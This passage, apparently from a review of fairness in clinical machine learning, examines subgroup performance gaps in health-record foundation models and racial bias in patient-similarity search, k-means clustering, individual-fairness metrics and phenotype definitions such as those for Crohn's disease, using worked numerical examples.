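The researchers measured the gaps between patient groups defined by sex, race and use of care. For use of care, they split patients into thirds by how many days a year they had contact with the hospital. They then ranked the seven models from the smallest gap to the largest and averaged the ranks. MOTOR had the best average, 3.20, while the other pretrained models averaged between 3.32 and 3.95 and the best conventional model averaged 6.12. The results were similar on the Boston data, where MOTOR averaged 3.08 and the conventional model 6.33.

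Ranks don't show the size of a gap. The average AUROC gap was 0.06 for MOTOR and 0.14 for the conventional model. The gap varied widely by condition, as these Columbia results show. Each cell lists the best conventional model first and MOTOR second.

| Condition | AUROC, all patients | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap by use of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.714 / 0.809 | 0.026 / 0.016 | 0.140 / 0.043 | 0.234 / 0.158 |
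| Heart attack | 0.828 / 0.845 | 0.022 / 0.049 | 0.134 / 0.059 | 0.261 / 0.081 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.882 / 0.876 | 0.110 / 0.010 | 0.097 / 0.053 | 0.130 / 0.053 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.807 / 0.759 | 0.067 / 0.077 | 0.072 / 0.070 | 0.226 / 0.054 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.581 / 0.789 | 0.174 / 0.028 | 0.419 / 0.218 | 0.173 / 0.068 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.720 / 0.619 | 0.216 / 0.126 | 0.100 / 0.041 | 0.260 / 0.248 |

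The clearest improvements are in use of care, which is encouraging because much of the trouble with thin records comes from patients who seldom attend. A plausible explanation is that models built on counts don't separate being ill from visiting often, and that pretraining on millions of sequences partly corrects this, though the benchmark doesn't test it. The gap for diabetes is still large, at 0.158.

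Δ has no sign, so it doesn't show which group fared worse. A model can also have small gaps because it is mediocre for everybody. One of the masked models, CORE-BEHRT, ranked well ahead of the conventional model on fairness (3.95), although its average AUROC was only 0.68, against 0.76 for the conventional model. This concern doesn't apply to MOTOR, whose average was 0.79. The racial comparison covers only Black and White patients, and race was missing for 61.7% of the patients at Columbia. For the rarest conditions, the gaps are calculated from very few people. The error scores for coeliac disease imply about one case per thousand, so a test set of at most 50,000 records would hold a few dozen cases, of whom probably only a handful were Black. The racial gaps of 0.419 and 0.218 for this condition therefore mean little.

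#### Rare conditions, few labels and other hospitals

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps little when fewer than 1% of patients have the condition, and suggest that it may fail to capture such events. We would expect something similar from how the loss is calculated. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer, the conventional model scored 0.720 and the best pretrained model 0.650. For stroke, the conventional model was slightly ahead. Training the pretrained models further on labelled cases didn't close the gap for stroke, and on the Boston data it made the predictions worse.

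But coeliac disease is about as rare as the leukaemia, and MOTOR raised its AUROC from 0.581 to 0.789, the largest gain on any task. One pretrained model also raised the AUROC for pancreatic cancer, which has roughly three cases per thousand, from 0.729 to 0.782. So rarity alone evidently doesn't determine whether pretraining helps. Some diseases may produce common events in the record that pretraining can pick up, while others don't, but nobody has shown this for these two.

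Having few labels is a separate problem from low prevalence, and here pretraining did help. With a small set of labelled patients, MOTOR's average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the conventional model. This improvement is useful for studying groups with few confirmed cases. However, MOTOR's average calibration error in that setting was 0.08, twice the conventional model's 0.04. Its ranking of patients was therefore more trustworthy than its risk estimates, which matter for a cohort rule that includes everyone above a 10% risk.

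The benefits also didn't transfer well between hospitals. A next-event model pretrained on Stanford's patients was run on Columbia's records, with the final logistic regression fitted locally. It did worse on every task than the same design pretrained at Columbia, and it also did worse than the conventional model. Patients at Columbia averaged 118.4 days with a recorded event per year, against 28.6 in the Stanford sample, so the event sequences given to the model differ greatly between the two hospitals. The test covered only one model and one pair of hospitals. Still, a small hospital that serves a distinctive population and can't afford to pretrain its own model can't count on getting Columbia's narrower gaps from a model pretrained elsewhere.

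### Comet and EHR2Path by subgroup

Comet is large enough to test whether scale improves performance for small groups, but Waxler and colleagues report only aggregate results and leave performance and calibration within subpopulations to future work. Of the 106 million patients in its training set, about 71% are White, 14% Black, 4% Asian, 1% American Indian or Alaska Native and 0.4% Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. Its largest version has a billion parameters and matched or beat conventional models on most of 78 tasks. The test set includes about 42,700 Pacific Islanders, enough for a subgroup analysis, but many of the disease tasks sampled only about 5,000 patients each, which would leave around 18 Pacific Islanders per task.

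Among people with sickle cell disease, which in the United States mainly affects Black people, Comet predicted who would have a painful crisis within two years with an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.886 for the best conventional model. Comet therefore works well for at least one mostly Black group of patients, but this result doesn't show how its performance compares between Black and White patients with the same condition.

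There is better evidence on uncommon conditions. Comet predicts an event by simulating a patient's future many times and counting how often the event occurs. For first diagnoses of six conditions, including dementia and heart failure, the researchers simulated 60 futures per patient. The lowest nonzero risk Comet could predict was therefore 1 in 60, or 1.7%, but each condition developed in fewer than 1.5% of patients, so most patients' true risks fall below that minimum. The largest Comet model had a higher AUROC than the conventional models for only one of the six, chronic lung disease, and the researchers think that more simulations might help. It did better on all six by a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, which rewards finding the few true cases without many false positives.

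Models can also predict a common disease when a patient has an uncommon one. The researchers tested whether Comet could distinguish nine diseases of the joints and connective tissue before patients were first diagnosed, flagging any disease to which it gave a risk of at least 10%. It flagged most patients for osteoarthritis at some point, whichever disease they turned out to have. Among patients with each of the other eight diseases, the correct disease was never the one flagged most often. It ranked second for five diseases, third for two and fourth for one. Waxler and colleagues attribute this partly to osteoarthritis being common among people with joint pain and partly to imprecise early diagnoses in the records. Larger models generally performed better on these diseases but still tended to favour the more common one.

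EHR2Path is much smaller, and its developers, Pellegrini and colleagues, did compare subgroups, though not by race. They used the Boston data and split the patients in each task by sex, into thirds by age, and into halves by how common their diagnoses were. Performance was not systematically worse for any one subgroup, though differences were somewhat larger by age. On some tasks, predictions were better for the half with rarer diagnoses. For example, accuracy in predicting whether an emergency patient would be admitted was 0.72 for that half and 0.65 for the other.

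That result offers little reassurance about rare diseases, because "rare" here means the less common half of patients when sorted by 18 broad categories such as respiratory or congenital disease. A child's rare metabolic disorder would be grouped into one of them. The result also reversed on the tasks closest to cohort membership, which involved naming the diagnoses at discharge. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.48 for rarer and 0.64 for more common conditions in the emergency department, and 0.53 versus 0.57 on the wards. The researchers warn that these scores are hard to compare because the two halves contain different sets of diagnoses. Their warning is fair, since both halves scored higher than all patients together, but it also makes the earlier result less reassuring.

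Richer input might help patients whose codes are sparse. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 73,181 intensive-care stays from the same Boston hospital. Adding chest X-rays or radiology notes to vital signs and demographics improved predictions of death and of long stays without adding bias by their measures, but any gaps between groups in the simpler models may well remain.

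### Can race be read from a representation?

Researchers also look for problems by probing the vector itself. They freeze a model, train a small classifier to predict race from its representations, and measure how well the classifier does. With some record models it will almost certainly do well, because race is part of the input. Comet's input contains a race token, and the sample record that Pellegrini and colleagues print begins with the patient's age, sex, insurance, race and language. Leaving such fields out wouldn't stop a model from picking up race, as Velichkovska and colleagues' work on vital signs showed.

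The worry is that a model will use race as a shortcut. If one group has historically received a diagnosis less often, a model that can recognise the group can reproduce that pattern without any medical evidence about the patient. On this view, a representation that reveals race is reason enough for concern.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relationship between how strongly versions of a chest X-ray model encoded race and how far their performance differed by subgroup. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, they took one pretrained model and tried several ways of using its internal layers to detect eight findings, such as pneumonia. They trained each version only on the findings and then probed it for race, sex and the angle of the X-ray. The probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.95 from the model's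 late layers and 0.88 from its early ones. Yet the early layers had the widest performance gaps between subgroups, the opposite of what we would expect if encoding race caused unequal performance. They conclude that researchers have to measure the gaps directly for each task.

Their study covers one model and one set of X-rays, and the result may differ for records, because race can enter a record through insurance, language and doctors' decisions about whom to test. Giving a model a patient's race can also help, as Zink and colleagues found with family history. Similarly, the small group in the admission example above got an accurate prediction only if something in the sequence identified it.

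A representation that gives a classifier no racial gap can still produce the wrong neighbours in a similarity search. A classifier learns a weight for each number in the vector and can set the weight on race to nearly zero, but cosine similarity has no such weights. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, the first 1 for a person with a disease and −1 for a person without it, and the second 1 or −1 for race. A classifier that uses only the first number identifies every patient correctly in both racial groups. For a patient at (1, 1), however, the cosine similarity is 0 both to someone with the same disease and a different race, at (1, −1), and to someone of the same race without the disease, at (−1, 1), so the two are rated as equally good matches.

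## How nearest neighbours and clusters treat small groups

The tie in the two-number example arose because cosine similarity counted disease and race equally. One remedy is to give each feature p its own weight w_p:

cos_w(x, y) = Σ_p w_p x_p y_p / ( √(Σ_p w_p x_p²) × √(Σ_p w_p y_p²) )

With equal weights, this is ordinary cosine similarity. With a weight of 1 on disease and 0 on race, the patient with the same disease scores 1 and the other scores −1. Choosing the weights is difficult when one group supplies only a few per cent of the data.

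### Learning what counts as similar

In *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity*, Kim and Dubin (2026) derive the weights from the outcome they want to predict. They fit a regression that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero, then use the size of the remaining coefficients as weights. For each new patient, they fit a separate model to the earlier patients who are most similar under those weights. In one simulation, 10 of the 20 features were irrelevant and about a tenth of patients had the outcome. The area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards finding true cases without many false positives, rose from 0.633 with ordinary cosine similarity to 0.776 with the learned weights. Calibration got worse, with the average gap between predicted and observed risk rising from 0.029 to 0.057. For deaths among real intensive-care patients, the area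 under the curve rose only slightly, from 0.456 to 0.465, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

Because the regression uses all patients, the majority mostly determines the weights. Suppose a blood marker raises risk by 20 percentage points per standard deviation in a group that makes up 3% of patients, and has no effect in anyone else. If the marker varies equally in both groups, a linear regression on all patients estimates its effect as 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points. Shrinkage may well reduce that to zero, and the similarity measure then leaves out the feature that matters most for the small group.

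A different problem is that cosine similarity can favour thin records. Kim and Dubin give an example with three vectors, A = (1, 2, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (1, 2, 2). C matches A on the first two features, yet the cosine similarity of A to B is 0.894 and to C only 0.745. If the numbers are counts of diagnosis codes, a nearly empty record ranks above a fuller one that contains everything in A's. The Jaccard coefficient reverses the order, because A and B share one of the two codes found in either record (0.5), while A and C share two of three (0.67).

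The Mahalanobis distance, which Dai and colleagues describe as widely used for comparing patients, adjusts for how much each feature varies:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. For a single feature, the formula gives the difference in standard deviations. The learned distance introduced earlier has the same form, but replaces Σ⁻¹ with a matrix P fitted to examples. The majority sets the scale here too. If a test result has a standard deviation of 10 across all patients but only 2 within a small group, a difference of 6 between two members of the group counts as 0.6, although it would count as 3 using the group's own standard deviation.

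### Where the labels for "similar" come from

Fitting P requires examples of patients who are alike and patients who are not. Clinicians can supply them, but their time is expensive, so developers often use data already in the record. In *Towards Cohort Intelligence*, Liu, Yip and colleagues (2023) calculate the Jaccard coefficient between the two patients' sets of diagnosis codes from all visits, for every pair of patients. For each patient, they label the five highest-scoring patients as similar and five randomly chosen others as dissimilar, then train a network to predict the labels.

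These labels carry over any difference in how fully doctors code illness. Suppose patients A and B have the same five chronic conditions, but B's doctors have coded only three of them. Patient C has just those three conditions, all coded. B's Jaccard coefficient is 3/5, or 0.6, with A and 3/3, or 1, with C, so B is more likely to be labelled similar to C, who is healthier, than to A. B's drugs and test results might indicate that A is the better match, but training penalises the network for departing from the code-based labels. Each patient also gets five "similar" labels, as with any fixed k, even when the data contain no real peer.

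Other sources of labels have related weaknesses. Dai and colleagues describe distances trained on disease onset, so that patients who developed the disease lie close together. Recorded onset is the date of diagnosis, so patients with undiagnosed disease are grouped with the healthy. Clinicians' judgements of similarity don't depend on codes, but clinicians who judge from the chart rely on the same incomplete records.

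There is also no standard way to check how good the matches are. Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) built *MED-COPILOT*, a medical assistant that gives a language model similar cases from a store of 36,000, half from a Boston hospital and half generated by a patient simulator. Adding similar cases raised one model's accuracy on two sets of medical questions from 0.846 to 0.851 and from 0.868 to 0.914. Better answers don't show that the retrieved cases resembled the patient, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no gold-standard dataset exists for judging that. Without one, a developer has no ready way to check whether matches are worse for Black patients than for White patients.

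### Borrowing a risk from the neighbours

The commonest use of neighbours is to predict what will happen to a patient from what happened to them. If N_k(x) is the set of k patients most similar to patient x, and yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the outcome and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk is

r(x) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, summed over the patients i in N_k(x)

The estimate is good if patients who look alike in the records face similar risks. An invented example shows what happens when they don't. In two groups, disease severity is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each point adds 5 percentage points to the risk of hospital admission. One group makes up 3% of patients, and its records capture only half of its members' severity, perhaps because they have fewer tests and diagnoses.

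A member of the small group with a true severity of 8 has a 40% risk, but the record shows a severity of 4. Patients in the majority with a recorded severity of 4 really have a severity of 4, and a risk of 20%. The small group's recorded values are squeezed into the range from 0 to 5, so its members are twice as densely packed there. Even so, they make up only 0.03 × 2 / (0.03 × 2 + 0.97), or 5.8%, of the patients recorded near 4. The neighbour estimate is

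0.942 × 20% + 0.058 × 40% ≈ 21%

which is about half the true risk. The error hardly touches the majority, whose members with a severity of 4 also get 21% instead of 20%.

Halving the risk estimates for a group can exclude far more than half of its eligible patients from a cohort. Suppose a hospital offers extra follow-up to everyone with an estimated risk above 30%. In both groups, 40% of patients truly exceed that level. The software includes all of these patients from the majority and none from the small group, because recorded severity in the small group never exceeds 5, where the estimated risk is only about 26%.

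Having ten times as many patients in the same proportions would not help. There would be more neighbours with recorded severity close to 4, but 5.8% of them would still come from the small group. Increasing the group's share would help somewhat: if it made up 30% of patients, the estimate would be about 29%. An overall calibration check would not detect the problem, because about 21% of all patients who receive an estimate of 21% are later admitted.

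In real records the damage would probably be less uniform, because under-recording varies from patient to patient and features such as emergency visits may partly reveal how ill someone is. But any feature affected by the same lack of access would have the same fault.

### The cost of searching only within the group

In the severity example, the estimate is easy to correct if the software can identify who belongs to the small group. Members with a recorded severity of 4 all have a true severity of 8, so searching only among them gives an estimate of about 40%. However, the nearest neighbours in this smaller pool are further away.

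How much further depends on the number of features. Suppose n patients are spread evenly over d features, each running from 0 to 1. A cube with sides of length r covers a fraction r^d of the space and so contains about n × r^d patients. To hold k neighbours, it needs sides of length

r = (k/n)^(1/d)

The table gives the share of each feature's range that the 50 nearest neighbours cover when software searches all 100,000 patients, and when it searches only the 3,000 in a group that makes up 3% of them.

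| Number of features | All 100,000 patients | 3,000 group members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 22% | 44% |
| 10 | 47% | 66% |

With one feature, the restriction does almost no harm. With five, a group member's nearest neighbours span nearly half the range of every feature, so a patient with moderate kidney disease may be matched with people who have almost none. The errors are largest for the sickest patients, because they have no sicker neighbours to balance the milder ones. With ten features, the search works badly for everyone, and the group's relative disadvantage shrinks. Real features are correlated, so a vector of 768 numbers behaves as if it had far fewer dimensions, but the trade-off remains.

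Using fewer neighbours doesn't solve this. To keep the neighbourhood as small as it is for the whole population, k would have to fall from 50 to 1.5, and an estimate from one or two people is too imprecise to be useful. Even with 50 neighbours, the standard error for a true risk of 40% is about 7 percentage points.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) describes a system that uses this kind of restricted search. It gives a language model earlier cases to consider when predicting whether an intensive-care patient will die. The software filters candidate cases by age, gender and race, ranks the rest by weighted cosine similarity on clinical measurements, and keeps only those with a final score above 0.8. The criteria are strict enough that apparently about 30% of patients have no suitable case. Patients from small groups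 have fewer candidates, so they are likely to be overrepresented among those 30%, even though the earlier cases are meant as a safeguard for them.

### Why k-means divides the majority

Clustering sorts all patients into groups at once, and small groups can disappear in the process. The usual method is k-means. A researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the software places K starting centres. It assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats both steps until nobody changes cluster. The aim is to minimise

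J = Σ_k Σ ‖x − μ_k‖²

where the inner sum runs over the patients x in cluster k, and μ_k is the cluster's centre. J is the total squared distance between patients and the centres of their clusters.

Every patient adds to J, so large groups dominate it much as they dominate the loss in pretraining. Consider 10,000 patients whose values on some measurement follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 200 patients with a different disease whose average is three standard deviations higher. A clinician looking for two clusters would want the 10,000 in one and the 200 in the other. Merging two clusters of sizes n₁ and n₂ whose centres are a distance D apart adds n₁n₂D²/(n₁ + n₂) to J, so merging these two groups adds

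(200 × 10,000 / 10,200) × 3² ≈ 1,765

Cutting the 10,000 down the middle gives two halves whose averages lie about 0.798 standard deviations on either side of the original centre, which reduces J by

10,000 × 0.798² ≈ 6,366

Splitting the majority reduces the within-cluster sum of squares far more than separating the 200 patients does, so k-means with two clusters divides the 10,000 into "high" and "low" halves and puts the 200 with the high half. Even if the 200 were six standard deviations away, adding them to the nearer half would increase the sum by about 5,200, less than the 6,366 reduction from splitting the majority.

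*Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (He, 2024) explains the same tendency with an equivalent formula. With two clusters, minimising J is the same as maximising N₁N₂‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², and N₁N₂ is largest when the clusters are equal in size. In the example, the clinically sensible division scores 18 million, while cutting the majority in half scores about 73 million. Researchers call this tendency towards equal-sized clusters the uniform effect. *Clustering* (2018) notes that k-means may split a dense cloud of points and group some of them with distant points to avoid a very large cluster.

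Using more clusters can help k-means find small groups. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) demonstrates this on three groups of unequal size. With K = 3, k-means did not recover the groups. With K = 6, it found both small groups and split the large one into four pieces, which a later step could merge. However, researchers often choose K by the elbow method, which picks the point after which extra clusters reduce J only slightly. Separating a small group reduces J only a little, so this method tends to choose too few clusters.

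The imbalance can also damage the large clusters. According to *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025), researchers can discard moderately small clusters and the rest will still be meaningful, but a single extremely small cluster can make all the clusters meaningless. Discarding small clusters is reasonable in a study of a disease's main patterns, but it defeats the purpose of a search for a rare subtype.

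Yudong He proposes a version of k-means in which the patients around one centre repel the other centres, so that centres don't crowd together in the largest group. In tests on 20 datasets, it matched standard methods on balanced data and did better on imbalanced data. Giving extra weight to small clusters is an older remedy, but it also magnifies the influence of outliers. In health records, small groups are hard to tell from outliers, because 200 unusual patients may have a rare disease or may have attended a clinic whose laboratory reports results in different units.

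### When disease subtypes differ by race

Researchers use clusters to propose subtypes of a disease, which may then guide treatment or trial design. *Capturing clinical heterogeneity* (Long, 2026) reviews this work and tries to explain why so little of it has reached clinical practice. The main obstacles are that there is no definitive outcome to validate clusters against, that results change with the choice of method, and that clusters are hard to interpret. Clusters built from health records and insurance claims may also reflect where the data came from rather than real differences between patients. Long also warns that clustering may encode existing inequalities. The review proposes a five-layer framework for validation and a reporting standard called CREST, which Long presents as a starting point.

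The severity example shows how differences in recording alone can produce subtypes with different racial make-ups. Suppose the small group is a racial minority, and a researcher runs k-means with two clusters on recorded severity. The boundary falls at 5, which puts every minority patient and half of the majority in the "mild" cluster. The researcher might conclude that the minority has a milder form of the disease, even though both groups have the same range of actual severity.

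The usual check, comparing outcomes between clusters, would appear to support the mistaken grouping, because about 13% of the mild cluster would be admitted to hospital, against 37.5% of the severe one. Comparing outcomes between racial groups within the mild cluster is more revealing. Minority patients there have an average risk of 25%, twice the 12.5% of majority patients, so the two groups are evidently not equally ill. Even this check fails if the outcome is recorded less often for minority patients.

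*Detecting comorbidity patterns in rare disease patients with machine learning* addresses the problem by comparing ethnicity, age, sex and body mass index across its clusters and reporting the differences. The researchers clustered patients with and without rare diseases separately, by their other conditions, using hierarchical clustering, which doesn't assume that clusters are roughly spherical. They acknowledge that demographic confounders may have entered the analysis, and suggest that the differences may reflect wider inequalities in access, diagnosis and outcomes.

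A cluster with a larger share of Black patients may reflect a real difference in biology, living conditions or treatment. It may also arise because one hospital with many Black patients codes more thoroughly than another, or because patients with poor access to care reach a specialist only when the disease is advanced. The make-up of the cluster doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that race causes the subtype or that a doctor should assume a Black patient has it. Finding the same cluster within each hospital, and among patients whose severity a clinician has measured directly, would make a real difference between patients more likely.

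Some studies build demographic differences into their clusters from the start. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying sex-specific sub-phenotypes of Alzheimer's disease progression using longitudinal electronic health records*, found five subtypes among 1,665 patients from a research network in the southeastern United States. The mostly female subtypes had later onset and longer duration, while the mostly male ones had more endocrine and metabolic disease. But the researchers openly state that they trained the patient representation partly to predict each patient's sex. This suits their aim of describing how Alzheimer's differs between men and women, but clusters that differ by sex are then no evidence that sex is the main dividing line in the disease. A representation trained to predict race would likewise be expected to yield clusters that differ by race.

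The Alzheimer's study also required patients to have a visit at least three years before their first diagnosis, another at least a year after it, and a prescription for a dementia drug. These requirements favour people with steady access to care. The researchers then analysed only progression pathways followed by at least 100 patients, so a pattern typical of a small ethnic group would have been unlikely to appear among the subtypes.

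### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give individual fairness, the criterion that similar people should receive similar treatment, a precise form. If d(x, y) is the distance between two people for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and M(x) is the probability that a system gives person x a certain outcome, then

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

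for every pair of people. Two identical people must have the same probability, and two people at a distance of 0.1 can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The attraction is that the rule protects individuals. A system can select equal shares of two groups and still treat particular people badly, for instance by choosing members of one group at random. Dwork and colleagues mention a decision-support project in cardiology that retrieves similar patients, and suggest it as a possible starting point for a fair distance measure.

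The rule depends entirely on the distance d. Dwork and colleagues say d should ideally reflect who is truly similar, and they call access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

If d comes from biased records, the rule can require the wrong result. Suppose d is the difference in recorded severity divided by 10, and M is the estimated risk. The minority patient with a true severity of 8 and the majority patient with a severity of 4 have the same recorded severity, so their distance is 0 and the rule requires identical estimates. A model that correctly gave them 40% and 20% would break the rule. The minority patient and a majority patient whose severity is also 8 have recorded severities of 4 and 8, so their distance is 0.4 and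 their estimates may differ by up to 40 points. The rule would therefore permit the nearest-neighbour estimates of 21% for the minority patient and 40% for the majority patient, although the two are equally ill.

The same thing happens at group level. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition guarantees equal average treatment of two groups only if the groups are close in earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance one group's members would have to move for the group to match the other. In the example, this distance is 0 on true severity, so the rule would guarantee equal average treatment. On recorded severity it is 0.25, so the rule would allow the average estimates to differ by up to 25 points.

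*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) separates the features a decision-maker would like to use from the features available, which may not reflect them. Using recorded similarity as it stands assumes that the two are essentially the same, a view the paper calls "what you see is what you get". *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) contrasts this with the assumption that groups are really equal and that any recorded difference comes from structural bias, which distorts distances between people from different groups. Neither assumption works for every condition. It would be a mistake to treat the sexes as equal for multiple sclerosis, or to take the records at face value in the severity example. Researchers have to decide for each condition, and they can't do so from the records alone.

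Another option is to ask people to define similarity. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, shows how to approximate a distance measure by asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions. The arbiter must know the field well and have no explicit biases. In a hospital, the arbiter would also need information beyond the record, such as from examining the patients. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) raises the deeper objection that similarity between people is a contested idea with several meanings that depend on context, so any single formula is likely to miss part of it. This objection seems weaker in medicine than in university admissions, for example, because doctors can often agree on what a comparison is for. Using a separate measure for each purpose would meet much of the objection.

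### Fair neighbour search

Some computer scientists use "fair" in a narrower sense, to mean that a neighbour search is equally likely to return any of the equally suitable records. Comparing a patient with millions of others is slow, so software often uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts records into buckets so that similar records tend to share one. The software then searches only the buckets that match the patient. A record in several matching buckets is more likely to come up than an equally suitable record in only one.

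Har-Peled and Mahabadi (2019), in *Near Neighbor*, designed a search that gives every record within a chosen distance of the query a nearly equal chance of selection. In its simplest form, the search picks a matching bucket with probability proportional to its size and draws a record from it at random. It then counts the matching buckets that contain the record, m, and accepts the record with probability 1/m, or else starts again. A record in three buckets comes up three times as often as a record in one but is accepted a third as often, so both have the same chance of selection. In tests on image and word data, the search came much closer to equal chances than ordinary hashing did.

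This removes a distortion that the search software introduces, which matters when a tool displays a handful of the hundreds of cases that qualify. It doesn't change the distances, so for the minority patient with a recorded severity of 4, a perfectly fair search would still draw 94% of the neighbours from less ill majority patients, and the estimate would still be 21%.

Wrong outcome labels among the neighbours are a separate source of error. If doctors missed a disease in some minority patients, those patients count as healthy when the software averages their outcomes. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, developed a way to check whether a nearest-neighbour classification would stay the same if up to a given number of labels were wrong. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 wrong labels among 1,000 records, too many to check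 one by one, so the method calculates bounds instead and returns "certified" or "unknown". It can also allow for small differences in a patient's own features. A hospital could use it to find patients whose classification depends on a few doubtful diagnoses, and send those charts to a clinician. But the method assumes that the features are right to within a small margin, and a record that shows half of a patient's severity is well outside it.

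## How phenotype rules and classifiers decide who is in a cohort

Neighbour searches and clustering show which patients resemble one another, but a study or clinical trial requires a definite list of patients. Researchers usually choose who to include with a hand-written phenotype definition or with a classifier and a probability cut-off. More recently, some have used a language model to check patients' charts against the written criteria.

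Each criterion in a hand-written definition excludes some people who don't have the disease and some who do. Sun, Bhave and colleagues (2022) give examples in *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness*. Women having a heart attack are less likely than men to report chest pain, so a definition based on chest pain will miss more women. A definition of high cholesterol that requires proof of treatment may miss Black patients, because one study of American veterans found that doctors prescribed them fewer heart-protecting drugs. Some criteria don't appear in the definition. For example, Wiley and colleagues note that many definitions from eMERGE, an American research consortium, were developed only on patients who had enrolled in a hospital's biobank.

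Developers usually review the charts of a sample of included patients, so they seldom see whom they have missed. They can estimate precision this way, but not sensitivity. Sun and colleagues cite a review of 33 validation studies of heart-attack definitions, all of which estimated precision but only 11 of which reported sensitivity.

### Five definitions of Crohn's disease

Sun and colleagues applied five published definitions of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, to records from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. The percentages below are calculated from their patient counts. The last column covers only Black and white patients.

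| Definition | Conditions | Patients | Women | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis | One of four Crohn's codes | 12,933 | 52.6% | 11.9% |
| First diagnosis | Any Crohn's code, no earlier history | 7,307 | 55.9% | 13.1% |
| Hospital, adults | A Crohn's code at an inpatient or emergency visit, aged 18 or over | 3,257 | 51.3% | 19.9% |
| Repeated diagnosis | Five Crohn's diagnoses in four years, no earlier history | 2,154 | 52.4% | 13.1% |
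| Hospital, general code | The general Crohn's code at an inpatient or emergency visit | 1,075 | 49.5% | 17.3% |

All five cohorts are named for the same disease, but the largest is 12 times the size of the smallest. Black patients make up 17–20% of the cohorts that require an inpatient or emergency visit and 12–13% of the others.

Sensitivity followed the same pattern. The two hospital definitions were more sensitive for men and for Black patients. The first-diagnosis and repeated-diagnosis definitions, which also accept outpatient visits, were generally more sensitive for women and for white patients. Sun and colleagues conclude that, at this hospital, men and Black patients are more likely to be diagnosed with or treated for Crohn's during an emergency or an admission, while women and white patients are more likely to be diagnosed or treated in an outpatient clinic.

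All five definitions produced a lower estimated prevalence among Black patients than among white patients. Sun and colleagues cite research finding that the true rates are about equal and that Black patients often go undiagnosed. The gap was smaller with the hospital definitions.

Precision was less consistent. The two definitions that exclude anyone with an earlier history of Crohn's were more precise for men, and the hospital definition for adults was more precise for women. Sun and colleagues infer from this that women are more likely to have an earlier, possibly related diagnosis in their records. That is possible, but the definitions also differ in their codes and visit requirements, either of which could produce the same pattern.

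### What a majority vote can establish

Nobody had reviewed these patients' charts, so Sun and colleagues used a majority vote as their reference standard, counting a patient as a true case if at least three of the five definitions included them. This takes almost no work, but it limits what the results can show.

All five definitions require a Crohn's code, so a person whose doctors never diagnosed the disease gets no votes, and missing that person doesn't lower any definition's measured sensitivity. The vote therefore can't detect the underdiagnosis of Black patients that Sun and colleagues suspect.

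The vote is also more likely to count people who have been in hospital as true cases. An adult seen only in outpatient clinics cannot meet either hospital definition, so she needs votes from all three others, including the one that requires five diagnoses in four years. An adult admitted once, with a first Crohn's code, can get three votes from that one visit. Someone who attends a clinic only occasionally may have Crohn's and still not count as a true case, so the sensitivity figures are best read as agreement with the other published definitions. The effect of the visit requirement is still credible because it also appears in the raw counts.

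For type 2 diabetes, Sun and colleagues compared three definitions, all of which require a drug prescription. The first accepts any drug that lowers blood sugar, including insulin. It identified 126,332 patients, with roughly equal sensitivity by race and sex. The second excludes insulin and identified 132,358, with higher sensitivity for Black patients and women. The third also excludes insulin but has a shorter drug list. It identified only 6,155, with higher sensitivity for white patients and men. Sun and colleagues suggest that excluding insulin explains the gaps, and that studies meant to include everyone with type 2 diabetes should consider accepting it. Insulin can't be the whole explanation, because the two definitions that exclude it have gaps in opposite directions. Sensitivity is also measured against a majority vote of the three definitions, and the third includes so few patients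 that a true case is usually one on which the first two agree.

### What unequal sensitivity does to a cohort

Suppose a group holds a share π of all true cases, and a definition has sensitivity s_b in that group and s_a in everyone else. If the definition includes nobody by mistake, the group's share of the cohort is

π s_b / (π s_b + (1 − π) s_a)

With 10% of true cases in the group, a sensitivity of 0.6 there and 0.9 elsewhere, this is

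0.06 / (0.06 + 0.81) ≈ 6.9%

Out of 1,000 true cases, the definition finds 60 of the 100 in the group and 810 of the 900 outside it. The group's share therefore falls from 10% of true cases to about 7% of the cohort. Any analysis of the group alone also has 60 patients instead of 100, which makes its standard errors about 29% larger.

But the share is a poor test of the definition. It depends only on the ratio of the two sensitivities, so a definition that found only 60% of cases in both groups would still give exactly the right share. False positives can also hide a shortfall. Suppose the definition wrongly includes another 200 people, and 40 of them belong to the group because it makes up 20% of the hospital's patients. The group's share is then 100 of 1,070, or 9.3%, which looks nearly right.

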